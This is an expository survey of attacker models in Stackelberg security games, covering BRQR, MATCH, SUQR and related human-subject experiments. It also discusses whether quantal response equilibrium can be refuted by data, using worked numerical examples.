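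BRQR with λ = 0.55 covered gate 6 19% of the time, and 6% of players attacked it. Gate 6 accounts for more than half of BRQR's lead over COBRA in structure 2. BRQR also left one gate, gate 8, unguarded, and 20% of players attacked it, but the defender loses only 1 from an attack there.

The two methods treat unlikely attacks differently. COBRA sets a cut-off, prepares for the worst attack within it and ignores the rest. Quantal response gives every gate some probability of attack, so a gate that few attackers want still gets guards if losing it would do serious damage. MATCH, a later method by Pita and colleagues, drops the cut-off without using a probability model.

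### How well the models predicted choices

Yang and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted players' choices. One measure is the share of players who did not choose the gate with the highest predicted probability. The other is the Euclidean distance between the predicted and actual distributions of choices, where 0 is a perfect match. The table gives both for the 70 games, and the models were fitted to data from other players.

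| Model of the attacker | Missed the predicted gate | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality (DOBSS) | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Prospect theory, either version | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| QRRU | 0.65 | 0.21 |

Under both models, the gate with the highest expected utility is the most likely target, so quantal response can't beat perfect rationality at predicting which gate an attacker will choose. Unlike perfect rationality, it also describes how the other two-thirds of the attacks are spread across the other gates.

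The second score makes it look somewhat better than it is, because DOBSS and prospect theory put all their probability on one gate, which the distance measure penalizes heavily. A forecast that gave every gate one chance in eight would have scored 0.63 or better in all 70 games, so beating 0.76 isn't much of an achievement. The defender's payoffs are stronger evidence because they show the quantal forecasts were good enough to plan with.

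### The pull of the least guarded gate

Players did not choose equally good gates equally often, although the logit formula predicts that they would. When DOBSS made the gates in structure 1 equally good, 36% of players chose gate 8, which had the lowest coverage (7%) and the smallest reward. People seem to choose a gate where they are unlikely to get caught more often than its expected utility justifies.

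QRRU (quantal response with rank-related expected utility) adds this preference to the formula. The probability of an attack on gate i becomes proportional to

exp(λ_u·U_i + λ_s·S_i),

where S_i is 1 for the gate with the least coverage and 0 for every other gate. The fitted values were λ_u = 0.6 and λ_s = 0.77. Having the least coverage therefore multiplies a gate's odds by e^0.77, or about 2.2, as much as an extra 1.3 points of expected utility would.

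In the seven original structures, QRRU and the two BRQR strategies performed about equally well. Yang and colleagues then ran a second experiment with 80 people and four new structures, chosen from those where the strategies differed most. In two of them, an attack on the gate least guarded under BRQR would hurt the defender badly, and in the other two she would lose only 1.

QRRU did significantly better in the first pair of structures. In one of them, BRQR covered gate 3 between 13% and 17% of the time because a successful attack there earned only 1 point. About 11% of players attacked it, and the defender lost 9 points when it was unguarded. QRRU covered the gate 35% of the time, and nobody attacked it. In the second pair, players chose the least guarded gate even more often, 35% of them in one case, but the defender lost so little there that the strategies performed about equally.

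The researchers picked the first pair because QRRU should help there, so the experiment shows that the correction works when it is needed but doesn't measure how often that happens. A defender could get much of the benefit by checking that she can tolerate losing her least guarded target.

### What the experiments leave untested

The players were online workers rather than terrorists or smugglers. Yang (2014), in *Human Adversaries in Security Games*, defends using them by citing research that finds terrorists psychologically normal and careful in their planning, and adds that poachers and fare dodgers are close to the general population. The closest thing to a direct check is an experiment by Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, with 27 current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. These experts were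 somewhat more precise than online workers, with a fitted λ of 0.91 against 0.77, but a strategy built on SUQR, a relative of quantal response, still beat DOBSS against them in all 22 payoff structures. The difference was statistically significant in 19 of them.

A player who took the certain point at gate 6 instead of opening gate 2 gave up only about two cents. An attacker who risks prison or death has far more reason to calculate carefully, but he may also be under more stress, and the experiments can't show which effect is larger.

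Real attackers also have to work out the coverage for themselves. *Toward Addressing Human Behavior with Observational Uncertainty in Security Games* (Pita, Yang and colleagues, 2011) showed players only five past placements of the guards. The fitted λ dropped to 0.12, probably because the model treated players' mistakes about the coverage as indifference to payoffs. BRQR was then optimized against an almost random attacker, and it covered one gate, worth 9 to the attacker, only 15% of the time. Half of the 18 players attacked that gate, which was the best one to attack. BRQR did better with anchoring added, but with 18 to 33 players per game, none of the differences between strategies was significant.

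Players got no feedback between games, so they couldn't learn from their results. The experiments therefore fit an attacker who strikes once, but a poacher who sets snares every week may stop making the mistakes that BRQR relies on.

The main results are averages, but a police force may care more about the worst case. In structure 2, the defender's expected loss at the worst gate that anyone attacked was 6 points under COBRA, 3.5 under BRQR with λ = 0.55 and about 0.25 under maximin. The defender averaged 1.4 points per attack under BRQR and −0.2 under maximin, so choosing BRQR would have gained about 1.6 points per attack, but with occasional losses far larger than any that maximin allows.

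## Modelling the attacker's errors or bounding the damage they can do

A defender who plans with BRQR accepts large losses at targets where she expects few attacks. In 2012, James Pita, who led the work on COBRA, and his co-authors proposed that she limit how much she can lose from each possible mistake by the attacker, instead of predicting attacks. Their algorithm, MATCH, outperformed BRQR in the largest experiment on security games up to that time, but a new model of the attacker outperformed MATCH a year later.

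### The case against estimating λ

Pita and colleagues argue that the defender is better off without a model of how the attacker chooses. In many security settings, past attacks are rare and the records are unreliable. To use BRQR, the defender has to estimate λ from this poor data or, like the Coast Guard in Boston, ask experts for a value. If the value is wrong, or if attackers don't follow the logit formula, BRQR leaves too few guards at targets that it wrongly predicts attackers will avoid.

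Data on terrorism is scarce, but park rangers can record hundreds of poaching attacks in a year, and Nguyen and colleagues expect plenty of data on fare dodging. A wrong value of λ also does little harm in some games, including the two-target example.

The conclusion is the weakest step because a model can be wrong and still lead to better plans than the alternative, which has assumptions of its own.

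### How MATCH works

MATCH starts, like the SSE, from an attacker who chooses his best target. The defender maximises γ, her expected utility from that attack. MATCH then adds a constraint for every other target i that she does not guard all the time:

γ − U_d,i ≤ β · (U_a,best − U_a,i)

The left side is how much worse off the defender is if the attacker mistakenly attacks target i. The right side is how much the attacker loses by that mistake, multiplied by a number β that the defender chooses. If he loses 2 points by attacking the wrong target, her payoff can be at most 2β points below γ, her payoff when he makes no mistake.

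In the two-target example, A is the attacker's best target as long as its coverage x is below 0.8. Choosing B by mistake costs him 4 − 5x, and it costs the defender an extra 2x − 1. She wants to cover A as much as the constraint allows, so she sets 2x − 1 = β(4 − 5x), which gives

x = (1 + 4β) / (2 + 5β).

| β | Coverage of A | Her loss if he attacks A | Her loss if he attacks B | Cost to him of choosing B |
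|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Infinite (SSE) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |

When β is 0, no mistake by the attacker may leave the defender worse off, so she plays maximin. As β grows, the constraint matters less and her coverage approaches the SSE. Pita and colleagues show that both results hold in security games generally. Even when β is very large, a mistake that doesn't lower the attacker's payoff must not lower the defender's either. She therefore cannot assume, as the SSE does, that he will break ties in her favour, and has to make the target she wants him to attack slightly more attractive to him.

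With β = 1, MATCH covers A 71% of the time, which equals the best coverage against a logit attacker with λ = 5 and is almost the same as COBRA's 70%. The methods differ at targets the attacker has little reason to choose. COBRA does not account for the risk there, BRQR allows a bad loss if it is unlikely enough, and MATCH limits the loss however unlikely the attack. Rahman and colleagues describe this as the difference between bounding the attacker's deviations and weighting them by their probability.

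The defender still needs judgement to choose β, which is an exchange rate between her losses and the attacker's. If we double all her payoffs in the two-target example and leave β at 1, her coverage of A falls from 71% to 67%, although only her units have changed. Pita and colleagues gave both players payoffs between −10 and 10, which makes β = 1 a natural choice, but a police force has no such common scale. MATCH also measures the attacker's mistakes by his expected utility, so it removes λ but still relies on his payoffs and on the assumption that he cares about expected utility.

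In his doctoral thesis, *The Human Element*, Pita (2012) describes two more limits of MATCH. It is not designed for attackers who see only part of the defender's strategy, and it protects less well than COBRA against small mistakes, which may be the most common ones. COBRA maximises the defender's worst-case payoff over all attacker choices within its margin, while MATCH lets the defender lose a little more for every point the attacker gives up.

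MATCH, a mixed-integer linear program, also ran orders of magnitude faster than BRQR's repeated local searches on random games with 10 to 50 targets. The comparison did not include PASAQ.

### MATCH against BRQR in 104 payoff structures

Pita and colleagues used a modified version of the online game with eight gates and three guards. They paid players $1.50 plus 15 cents per point on a random sample of their games, whereas Yang and colleagues had paid one cent per point. Players also learned the result of each game immediately. Two extra games had one obviously best gate, and Pita and colleagues excluded anyone who did not choose it, leaving 363 people who played 8,823 games. The researchers kept β at 1 throughout and set λ to about 0.75, the earlier estimate.

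The first comparison used four payoff structures from Yang and colleagues' study. The two algorithms gave similar plans for these, with no gate's coverage differing by more than 12.6 percentage points. MATCH still did significantly better in two of the four, and there was no significant difference in the other two.

For the main test they generated 1,000 payoff structures, with the two players' payoffs ranging from unrelated to nearly opposite. They measured how far the two plans differed in each structure, then picked 100 spread across the range of differences. Earlier studies had used ten at most. The sample is fairer than that of Yang and colleagues, who had thrown out structures where the plans were alike. However, the plans rarely differ much in random games, so the sample probably still contains more games where they do than a defender would meet by chance.

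The researchers also used a chi-squared test to check the logit model's forecasts. The test compares how many players chose each gate with how many the model predicted, and rejects the model if differences at least as large as those observed would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

| Logit forecast | MATCH better | No significant difference | BRQR better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 40 | 40 | 3 | 83 |
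| Not rejected | 2 | 12 | 3 | 17 |
| All structures | 42 | 52 | 6 | 100 |

Pita and colleagues sum this up by saying that MATCH did at least as well as BRQR in over 90% of structures. That figure counts every draw in MATCH's favour, and with only 25 to 42 players per structure, the experiment would have missed many real differences. MATCH's 42 wins to BRQR's 6 are better evidence, and are too lopsided to be luck.

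The table shows that MATCH beat BRQR 40 to 3 in games where the test rejected the logit model's forecast. In the other games, BRQR won 3 to 2, with 12 draws. MATCH's advantage therefore came almost entirely from games in which the logit model had failed. This supports the claim that a bad model hurts the defender, but it gives no reason to think that a good model would lose to MATCH. Pita and colleagues are more pessimistic. Because BRQR won only 3 of the 17 games in which its forecast might have been right, they suggest that a model may have to be highly accurate before it is worth using.

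The figure of 83 probably exaggerates how bad the forecasts were. Suppose the model gives a gate a 0.5% chance of attack, or 0.2 expected attacks from 40 players. Two attacks on that gate are enough to reject the whole forecast, even if the model is right about the other 38 players.

### New values of λ

BRQR might have lost only because 0.75 was the wrong λ. Pita and colleagues tested this on 15 of the 42 structures that MATCH had won: five where the two plans differed most, five where the defender's payoffs differed least and five where her payoffs differed most. They fitted λ to the choices in each structure separately and had 41 new people play against MATCH and the updated BRQR.

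The new values of λ ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, and 11 of the 15 were below 0.75. MATCH, still with β = 1, was significantly better in 8 structures and worse in none. The test rejected the logit forecast in all 15 structures.

The effect of λ on the plan varied widely. In one structure, cutting λ from 0.75 to 0.48 changed the eight coverages by a total of only 0.07. In another, cutting it to 0.43 changed them by 0.40. Where λ fell to 0.01, the total was 3.1, so about half of the three guards' time moved to different gates. A wrong λ therefore badly misplaces the guards in some games and does almost no harm in others, and the defender has to try several values to tell which kind of game she is in.

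Pita and colleagues conclude that data from one game cannot give the λ for another. Sampling error is unlikely to explain why the estimates of λ differ between games. Each structure had roughly 50 to 80 choices, and if the expected utilities of the chosen gates had a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of λ would be a little over 0.1. More likely, the model has the wrong form, and the fitted λ changes from game to game to compensate. For example, a single λ fitted to a mixture of random and precise attackers varies with the coverage.

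All 15 structures were ones where MATCH had won. The result therefore shows that a better λ does not fix BRQR's poor performance where it did worst, but it doesn't show how a better λ would affect the other 58 structures. Some of the original wins must also have been partly luck, so MATCH would probably have won fewer than 15 the second time even if BRQR had not changed.

### Subjective utility quantal response

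Some of the same researchers soon suggested, in *Modeling Human Adversary Decision Making in Security Games* (Nguyen, Pita and colleagues, 2013), that the logit formula had failed because people are not driven by expected utility. If so, the defender could keep the noise in the attacker model but replace expected utility with another quantity for the attacker to maximise.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this in their longer paper of the same year, which reports on 547 people and 11,102 games. Their model was SUQR, which puts a weighted sum of coverage, reward and penalty in place of expected utility:

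Û_i = w₁·x_i + w₂·R_a,i + w₃·P_a,i

The probability of an attack on gate i is then proportional to exp(Û_i). Nguyen and colleagues fitted the weights to 33 people's choices in ten of Pita's games and got w₁ = −9.85 for coverage, w₂ = 0.37 for the reward and w₃ = 0.15 for the penalty.

With these weights, ten percentage points of extra coverage divide the odds of an attack on a gate by e^0.985, or about 2.7, as much as lowering the reward by 2.7 points would. This effect is the same at every gate, whereas under expected utility it depends on the gate's reward and penalty. The same extra coverage lowers the attacker's expected payoff by 1.6 points at a gate with a reward of 8 and a penalty of −8, but by only 0.4 points at a gate with a reward of 2 and a penalty of −2.

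The two models can therefore disagree about which gate is more attractive. Suppose the first gate has a reward of 8, a penalty of −8 and coverage of 37.5%. The second has a reward of 1, a penalty of −3 and coverage of 5%. Their expected utilities are 2 and 0.8, so a logit attacker with λ = 0.76 chooses the first gate about 2.5 times as often as the second. Under SUQR, he chooses the second about 3.9 times as often as the first. The earlier experiments had already found that attackers favour lightly guarded gates with small rewards. QRRU added a bonus for the least guarded gate to the logit formula, while SUQR includes the preference in every comparison between gates.

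Nguyen and colleagues think people may use a simple rule of thumb instead of multiplying probabilities by payoffs. They cite older psychology research in which plain weighted sums predicted well, while more complex models risked fitting noise.

They then ran the chi-squared test on 100 of Pita's payoff structures. The test did not reject SUQR's predictions in 51% of them. The figure was 44% for a version of SUQR with two more weights, for the defender's reward and penalty, and 8% for the plain logit with λ = 0.76.

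The gap between 51% and 8% is large, but the comparison favours SUQR somewhat, because its weights came from Pita's players while the plain logit's λ came from an older experiment. Pita and colleagues had also not rejected the plain logit in 17 of their 100 structures, so the two teams must have run the test somewhat differently. SUQR's forecast still failed in about half of the games.

### SUQR against MATCH

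SU-BRQR computes the defender's best plan against a SUQR attacker the same way BRQR does against a logit attacker. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with MATCH in 22 new payoff structures, chosen so that the two algorithms' plans differed, with at least 45 online workers per game. SU-BRQR was significantly better in 13 structures and MATCH in 1, while the other 8 showed no significant difference.

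Three variants of MATCH also use the SUQR model. SU-MATCH measures the attacker's mistakes in subjective utility instead of expected utility. MATCHBeta keeps expected utility but tunes β, computing the MATCH plan for 100 values between 0 and 5 and keeping the one that would do best for the defender against a SUQR attacker. SU-MATCHBeta makes both changes. The table counts significant differences in the 22 structures.

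| Version of MATCH | Won–lost against original MATCH | Won–lost against SU-BRQR |
|---|---|---|
| MATCH (β = 1) | – | 1–13 |
| SU-MATCH | 11–3 | 2–8 |
| MATCHBeta | 6–1 | 2–8 |
| SU-MATCHBeta | 8–1 | 3–5 |

Each change improved MATCH, and the two together nearly closed the gap. Eight tosses of a fair coin split 5 to 3 or more unevenly about 73% of the time, so the last row gives little reason to prefer either method on performance. Nguyen and colleagues still recommend SU-BRQR, partly because testing many values of β takes a long time in large games.

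Both improvements use the SUQR model, one to measure the attacker's mistakes and the other to choose β. A defender who adopts them needs data on how attackers choose, a requirement Pita and colleagues had set out to avoid.

### Intelligence experts and a larger game

The weights came from online workers in one kind of game, so Nguyen and colleagues tested how well they carried over. They started with the 27 Israeli intelligence experts, who earned more than the workers in 34 of 44 games, although the difference was significant in only 9. SU-BRQR with the workers' weights beat DOBSS against these experts in every payoff structure.

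Against MATCH, the same plan won only 6 to 3, with 13 draws. With 27 players, a draw is weak evidence either way, and a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 about half the time. So the experiment gives strong evidence that planning for error beats planning for perfect rationality against these experts, but almost no evidence about which way of planning for error is better.

When Nguyen and colleagues refitted the weights to the experts' choices, they got −11.0 for coverage, 0.54 for the reward and 0.35 for the penalty. Although they stress that the order of importance had not changed, the experts gave a point of penalty 0.65 times the weight of a point of reward, compared with 0.41 times for the workers. An attacker who maximises expected utility would use a ratio of 0.6 at a gate with average coverage (37.5%), so on this measure the experts were closer to expected utility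 than the workers. The researchers had too little access to the experts to test a plan built on the new weights.

They ran that test with online workers in a larger game, with 24 targets and 9 guards. With the old weights, SU-BRQR beat MATCH 8 to 3, with 11 draws. They then refitted the weights to 388 choices from this game, which gave −15.29, 0.53 and 0.34. In a second comparison with these weights, SU-BRQR won 11 to 1, with 10 draws.

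All three weights grew by at least 40%, which means players in the larger game responded more sharply to the numbers on the screen. Nguyen and colleagues had expected the tedium of comparing 24 targets to change people's behaviour, but it did not make them choose more randomly. The old weights beat MATCH but did noticeably worse than new ones, so a defender who borrows parameters from another setting can expect to lose some of the benefit.

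### What attackers maximise

The 2012 and 2013 results are consistent if BRQR's weakness was its use of expected utility. BRQR lost to MATCH 42 to 6, while a model-based plan with the same logit noise but a different utility function beat MATCH 13 to 1. This evidence is indirect, because Nguyen and colleagues did not run plain BRQR in their 22 structures, which differ from the 100 that Pita and colleagues used.

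There is also evidence, though it is weaker, that the model should include noise. SU-MATCH, which uses the better utility but no probabilities, lost 8 to 2 to SU-BRQR, which uses both. Most of that difference disappeared once Nguyen and colleagues also tuned β.

Cui and John (2014), in *Empirical Comparisons of Descriptive Multi-objective Adversary Models in Stackelberg Security Games*, refitted nine models of players' utility to the choices of 1,049 players in three sets of games. They scored each model by how well it fitted, with a penalty for extra parameters. All nine models used the logit rule, so the comparison tests assumptions about what players try to maximise but doesn't test the logit rule as a model of their errors.

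Plain expected utility scored worst in all three data sets. When Cui and John fitted the models to each player separately, it was the best model for only 14 people. Allowing for players' attitudes to risk improved the model a little, and giving coverage its own weight improved it much more.

In each data set, the best model also included the defender's payoffs. These had about a tenth as much weight as the attacker's own payoffs in one set and about the same weight in the other two. Cui and John had expected attackers to sacrifice some of their own reward to hurt the defender. Her payoffs did help to predict choices, but spite may not be the reason. In the five-weight model that Nguyen and colleagues fitted, the weights on the defender's payoffs are both positive, so players slightly preferred gates where she did better.

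No single model suited every player. In the largest data set, a weighted sum of all five numbers on the screen was the best fit for 282 of 653 players, more than any other model. Planning against one average attacker, as SU-BRQR does, ignores these differences.

These findings also bear on robust methods that do not use λ. *Monotonic Maximin* proposes a rule that assumes only that the attacker chooses better targets at least as often as worse ones. In simulations, the rule outperformed MATCH, the SSE and several logit plans against attackers who satisfied this assumption. But if "better" means higher expected utility, people who prefer a lightly guarded gate with a small reward do not satisfy it.

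Both teams judged the algorithms by the defender's average payoff, but MATCH is designed to limit her loss from any single mistake by the attacker. MATCH may do better on a measure of that loss, which neither team reported. A defender who cares mostly about the worst attack could still prefer MATCH to SU-BRQR, even if it gave her a lower average payoff.

SUQR's main weakness is that its weights depend on the payoffs used to fit them. The two-target example has rewards of 4 and 1 and no penalties, so its stakes are much smaller than those in the online games. With the workers' weights, SUQR predicts that the attacker is indifferent when A's coverage is 56%, compared with 80% under expected utility. At the 71% coverage that MATCH recommends, SUQR predicts that only about 4% of attacks go to A, while a logit model with λ = 5 predicts about 90%. Because the weight on coverage is fixed, coverage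 determines almost all of SUQR's prediction when payoffs are small. Nobody has tested people on this example, but a model that weights coverage this heavily regardless of the stakes is unlikely to be accurate for every game.

The weights can even change sign. De Nittis and Trovò describe experiments with repeated games in which attackers chose targets with moderate to very low coverage, yet the fitted weight on coverage was positive every time, which implied that they preferred heavily guarded targets. The model's linear formula could not represent the attackers' actual behaviour. The researchers replaced coverage with an S-shaped function of it, under which people underweight low and medium probabilities of being caught and overweight high ones. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* also reports that SUQR predicts better with a curved response to probability, and that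 the curve differs from the one in prospect theory.

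## Whether quantal response equilibrium can be refuted by data

Several of the attacker models did well only after researchers refitted λ or the weights to each new game. A model that can always be adjusted may fit any data, and economists had already asked whether this is true of quantal response equilibrium (QRE). By 2004, QRE had matched behaviour in so many experiments that Camerer, Ho and Chong wanted it to replace Nash equilibrium as the standard benchmark. Haile and colleagues then proved that these good fits were weaker evidence for QRE than they seemed.

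### Any outcome can be an equilibrium

The general definition of QRE requires that the random disturbances to players' expected utilities average zero, but it does not specify their distribution. Researchers almost always assume that the disturbances are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning each is drawn separately from the same distribution.

Haile and colleagues' theorem applies when a researcher drops either half of the assumption that disturbances are independent and identically distributed across actions. In any simultaneous-move game with finitely many players and actions, any choice frequencies that give every action a positive probability are a QRE for some disturbances that are independent but not identically distributed, and also for some that are identically distributed but not independent.

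Suppose that in the two-target game the guard covers A 60% of the time and the attacker chooses B 90% of the time. Both players seem to favor their worse option. Attacking A is worth 1.6 to the attacker and attacking B only 0.6, while the guard loses 0.9 on average by standing at A and 0.1 by standing at B.

To match the attacker's choices with independent disturbances, set A's disturbance to zero. Let B's be +1.5 with probability 0.9 and −13.5 with probability 0.1, which averages zero. B then looks worth 2.1 nine times out of ten, so he attacks it 90% of the time. For the guard, set B's disturbance to zero and let A's be +1 with probability 0.6 and −1.5 with probability 0.4. Guarding A then looks better 60% of the time. Each player is responding to the other's actual frequencies, so this is a QRE. (The formal definition needs smooth distributions, but narrow bell curves can replace the fixed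 values.)

Identically distributed disturbances can do the same. Suppose A's disturbance is uniform between −10 and 10, and B's is 2 higher, except that when this would take it past 10, it is 18 lower instead. Both disturbances are then uniform between −10 and 10, but 90% of the time B's is 2 higher, which is more than the 1 point that separates the targets.

With more than two actions, the independent construction handles the actions in order. Suppose the attack shares on three targets are 50%, 30% and 20%. The first target's disturbance is so large that its sign alone determines whether that target is attacked, and it is positive half the time. When it is negative, the sign of the second target's disturbance determines whether the second target is attacked. That disturbance is positive 60% of the time, which gives the second target 30% of attacks. The third target gets the remaining 20%.

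### What a good fit proves

A good fit in one game is therefore little evidence for QRE, however many times people play the game, unless the researcher has restricted the disturbances in advance. Without some assumption about the attacker's errors, any payoffs are compatible with any attack frequencies, so a defender who does not know the attacker's payoffs can learn nothing about them from the frequencies in one game.

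Haile and colleagues say that the theorem "implies no critique of the QRE notion". The theorem concerns a way of testing QRE, and they acknowledge that every application they knew of assumed i.i.d. disturbances, usually with the logit formula. That formula can be very restrictive, because in most games the logit equilibria for all values of λ form a thin curve through the possible outcomes.

Logit QRE is not always restrictive, though. In one three-by-three game from McKelvey and Palfrey's 1995 paper, it gives one of each player's actions almost no probability once λ is large enough. The remaining probability can be split between the other two in almost any way that gives the Nash action the larger share. A good fit in that game shows little more than that players avoided a bad action. Haile and colleagues recommend simulating the range of outcomes that a model allows in a game before interpreting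 its fit.

### Outcomes that the usual assumptions rule out

Goeree and colleagues replied in 2005 with "regular" QRE, which drops the disturbances and keeps only the four conditions on choice probabilities described earlier. The important one here, monotonicity, requires a player to choose a better action more often than a worse one.

In the two-target game, this excludes most outcomes. If coverage of A is below 80%, A is the better target, so it must receive more than half of the attacks. The guard then does better at A, so she must cover it more than half the time. Coverage of A can't be above 80%, because B would then be the better target and receive most attacks, and the guard would have to be at B more often than at A. Every regular QRE therefore has at least half of the attacks on A and coverage of A between 50% and 80%. These outcomes fill 15% of the square of all combinations of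 attack rate and coverage, and the backwards outcome above lies outside that region.

Data can refute regular QRE even in a single game. In Ochs's matching pennies experiment, the first three blocks of plays fall inside the range that regular QRE permits. The last block falls outside it, so no regular response function explains that block, but it has only four plays. The security experiments give stronger evidence against regular QRE. Players strongly preferred one lightly guarded gate among several with equal expected utility, whereas regular QRE requires them to choose those gates equally often.

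The 2018 primer by Goeree and colleagues accepts that the theorem holds for QRE in its most general form, but calls the empirical-content critique "irrelevant" because researchers do assume i.i.d. disturbances. That is a fair description of practice, but whether the assumption is reasonable remains open, and the 2005 paper itself gives reasons for doubt. A 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. Errors may also be larger for some targets than for others.

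Suppose three targets are worth 1, 2 and 3, and the attacker judges the last two almost exactly but the first very badly, with an error variance of 10. He then attacks the worst target about 26% of the time and the middle one almost never. Goeree and colleagues put the worst target's share at about one half, which would need a much larger variance. They knew of no systematic evidence that people behave like this, but an attacker who has studied two sites and knows the third only by rumour might do so.

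The i.i.d. assumption also rules out some behaviour that looks sensible. Velez and Brown (2019), in *The paradox of monotone structural QRE*, showed this for players with at least three actions. Suppose three targets are worth 0, 1 and 3, and attackers choose them 3%, 35% and 62% of the time. Better targets get more attacks, but i.i.d. disturbances cannot produce these shares because they never give the middle target more than a third of the attacks.

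To see why, take any three disturbances and assign them to the targets in all six possible orders, which are equally likely. The middle target is not chosen in the two orders that give the best target the largest disturbance, or in the one that gives the middle target the smallest and the worst target the largest. Of the three remaining orders, there are two in which it cannot be chosen both times, because the best target's payoff exceeds its own by more than its own exceeds the worst target's. It is therefore chosen in at most two of the six orders. Velez and Brown prove the same limit for every disturbance model that satisfies monotonicity. Regular QRE avoids the limit because it does not derive choices from disturbances.

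### One λ or two

If both players must have the same λ, the possible logit equilibria of the two-target game lie on a curve instead of filling 15% of the square. This restricted version failed in the asymmetric games of McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber, who then gave each player a separate λ.

Giving each player a separate λ removes almost all the restrictions that the logit formula had added. Suppose 90% of attacks hit A and its coverage is 70%. An attacker with λ = 4.4 and a defender with λ = 1.06 reproduce these figures exactly, and some pair of λs does the same for every point inside the regular QRE range. The researcher has fitted two numbers with two parameters, so the separate λs count as a finding only if the same pair predicts what those players do in a different game.

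*Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* adds symmetry across players and actions to the regular conditions without assuming the logit formula. Suppose both players in the two-target game follow the same rising curve, of any shape, when responding to a gap in expected utility. The player with the larger gap must then choose the better action more often. In the example above, the defender's gap is larger (0.8 against the attacker's 0.5), but she picks her better action 70% of the time and he picks his 90%, so the condition fails.

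| Version | Outcomes allowed in the two-target game | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|
| QRE with disturbances that are only independent, or only identically distributed | Any with no zero probabilities | 100% |
| Regular QRE, or logit with a λ for each player | At least half of attacks on A, coverage of A from 50% to 80% | 15% |
| The same response curve for both players | Part of that range | 8% |
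| Logit with one λ | A curve | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium | A point | 0% |

Testing symmetry across players requires a common unit for their payoffs, and the result can depend on which unit the researcher picks. In the third block of Ochs's data, attackers chose their better option 61% of the time and defenders 70%. Measured in points, attackers had the larger payoff gap between their options (0.51 against 0.22) but chose the better one less often, so the data violate symmetry. Measured in money, defenders had the larger gap, because each of their points was worth four times as much, and the data fit. The payoffs of a police force and a smuggler have no common unit.

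### Risk aversion

Haile and colleagues report that in 2003 Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected QRE with i.i.d. disturbances in an asymmetric matching pennies game, then fitted the data by adding a risk aversion parameter.

In Ochs's first block of the two-target game, for example, coverage of A was 63%, which made attacking A better than attacking B by 0.83 points, yet only 53% of attacks went to A. If an attacker values a prize at its square root, the prize of 4 counts as 2 and the gap falls to 0.10. Quantal response then predicts an almost even split. The defender's responses do not change, because she loses either 1 or nothing, and curving her utility only rescales the difference between those two outcomes.

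A risk-aversion parameter is easier to justify as an insight than a second λ, because researchers can also measure risk aversion outside the game, using lotteries, and check whether the two estimates agree. In the security experiments, however, Cui and John found that allowing for attitudes to risk improved the fit only a little.

There is also evidence that the curvature is not risk aversion. Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, paid subjects in percentage points of the chance to win a prize. Someone who maximises expected utility should value every extra point equally, whatever her attitude to risk. Most subjects still behaved as if each extra point were worth less than the last. So the 2003 parameter may describe a real regularity that is mislabelled as risk aversion.

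### Wrong beliefs

QRE allows players to make mistakes but assumes that they correctly predict how often others will make them. Goeree and Louis (2018), in *M Equilibrium*, argue that this asks far more of players than the equilibrium assumption behind Nash does, because players who make mistakes would all have to find the same solution to equations that even a perfect reasoner can solve only approximately.

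M equilibrium requires only that players choose actions more often the better they look, and that their beliefs rank the actions correctly, though the beliefs may otherwise be wrong. In the two-target game, an attacker may think that coverage of A is 10% or 75%, since A is the better target either way. The theory has no parameters to fit, and it predicts a set of outcomes instead of a point. In this game, the set is the same 15% of the square as for regular QRE.

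Goeree and Louis tested quantal response equilibrium (QRE) on five versions of matching pennies, chosen so that the predictions of Nash equilibrium, QRE and level-k each stay the same across versions. People's choices differed substantially between versions, and their stated beliefs did not match how the others played. These results clearly refute the point predictions. The data were consistent with M equilibrium, but its test was easier because it predicts a region rather than a point. *S Equilibrium* (2023) argues that these regions can be unrealistically large even in simple games.

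In noisy belief equilibrium, which Evan Friedman proposed in 2019, players best respond to beliefs that vary at random around the truth. Friedman and Ward combined this with regular QRE, so that players err in both their beliefs and their choices. They asked players for their beliefs as well as their choices, because choices alone would have tested the combined model only weakly. Their games resemble the two-target game, with a prize of 20 at one target and a prize at the other that took six values. Players saw no results during the experiment.

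The data matched the predictions about changes but not those about levels. People chose an action more often when they believed it was worth more, and their beliefs moved in the same direction as the other side's behaviour. But for some beliefs, players in the attacker's position chose the worse target more often than the better one, which violates monotonicity. Players in the guard's position expected attackers to overwhelmingly choose the richer target, but the attackers split fairly evenly.

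Friedman and Ward explain the guards' error by supposing that the attacker's role makes people think harder about their opponent. Unlike the separate λs, this explanation has support from other games, which they included to test it. Players in the attacker's role reasoned further ahead in those games too, and their depth of reasoning there correlated strongly with the measure inferred from beliefs in the main games.

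Little of this affects the quantal Stackelberg model, because its attacker sees the coverage and has nothing to predict. The online gate games are evidence against noisy beliefs being the only source of error, because players could read the exact odds on the screen and still did not pick the best gate in two-thirds of their choices.

### Tests across several games

Comparing behaviour across games gives a stronger test, provided that the disturbances have the same distribution in every game. In a two-target game, raising coverage of A from 60% to 70% cuts A's advantage over the other target from 1 point to 0.5. If attacks on A then rise, no fixed distribution of disturbances can explain the increase.

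For any number of actions, let u and u′ be a player's expected utilities in two games, and p and p′ the choice probabilities. QRE with fixed disturbances requires

Σ_j (u′_j − u_j)(p′_j − p_j) ≥ 0,

so that on balance probability moves towards the actions that gained most. Similar inequalities hold for longer chains of games. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, built a statistical test from them and applied it to a series of matching pennies games. They rejected QRE soundly when they pooled all the players, but could not reject it for more than half of them individually. They put this down to differences between people. One person's choices also give the test less power, so some of those passes may mean little.

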